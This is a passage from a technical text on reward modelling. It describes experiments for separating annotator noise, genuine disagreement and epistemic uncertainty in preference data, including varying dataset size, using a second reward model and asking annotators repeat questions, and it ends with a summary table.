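A developer can often identify the source of a spread by changing one part of the process and checking whether the spread changes. To test a reward model that predicts a variance, the developer could train it on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons from the same group of annotators. The variance should level off if it measures disagreement, but keep falling if it measures uncertainty from limited data. Reversing labels, as Sun and colleagues did, changes the consistency of the data but not the amount.

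For GRPO, she could score the same group of outputs with a second reward model trained on new comparisons. The two models should rank the outputs similarly if their quality really differs, and differently if the first model's scores differ only because of noise. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may share an error.

The table lists what she should expect from each change. Repeated votes let her separate noise from disagreement with the formula given earlier, and an option to abstain shows how many annotators have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues add that with a single abstain option, she can't tell annotators who consider two answers equal from those who find them impossible to compare, so the form needs a separate option for each.

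| Change | Spread it should move | Expected result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw new outputs for the same prompt and score them with the same reward models | Output variability | Scores differ between outputs, and their average settles as the sample grows | With only one reward model, how much of the difference is its own error |
| Ask the same annotator about the same pair again | Annotator noise | Some choices change, and averaging her votes reduces the noise | Whether she wavered or had no preference |
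| Ask more annotators, once each | Uncertainty about the vote share | The share settles, but the split remains | Whether the split comes from noise or disagreement |
| Ask more annotators, several times each | Uncertainty about the amount of disagreement | Differences between people remain after their own votes are averaged | Whether they have different values or read the question differently |
| Retrain several reward models on new comparisons of the uncertain kind of answer | Epistemic uncertainty | The models' score gaps move closer together | Errors that all the models share |
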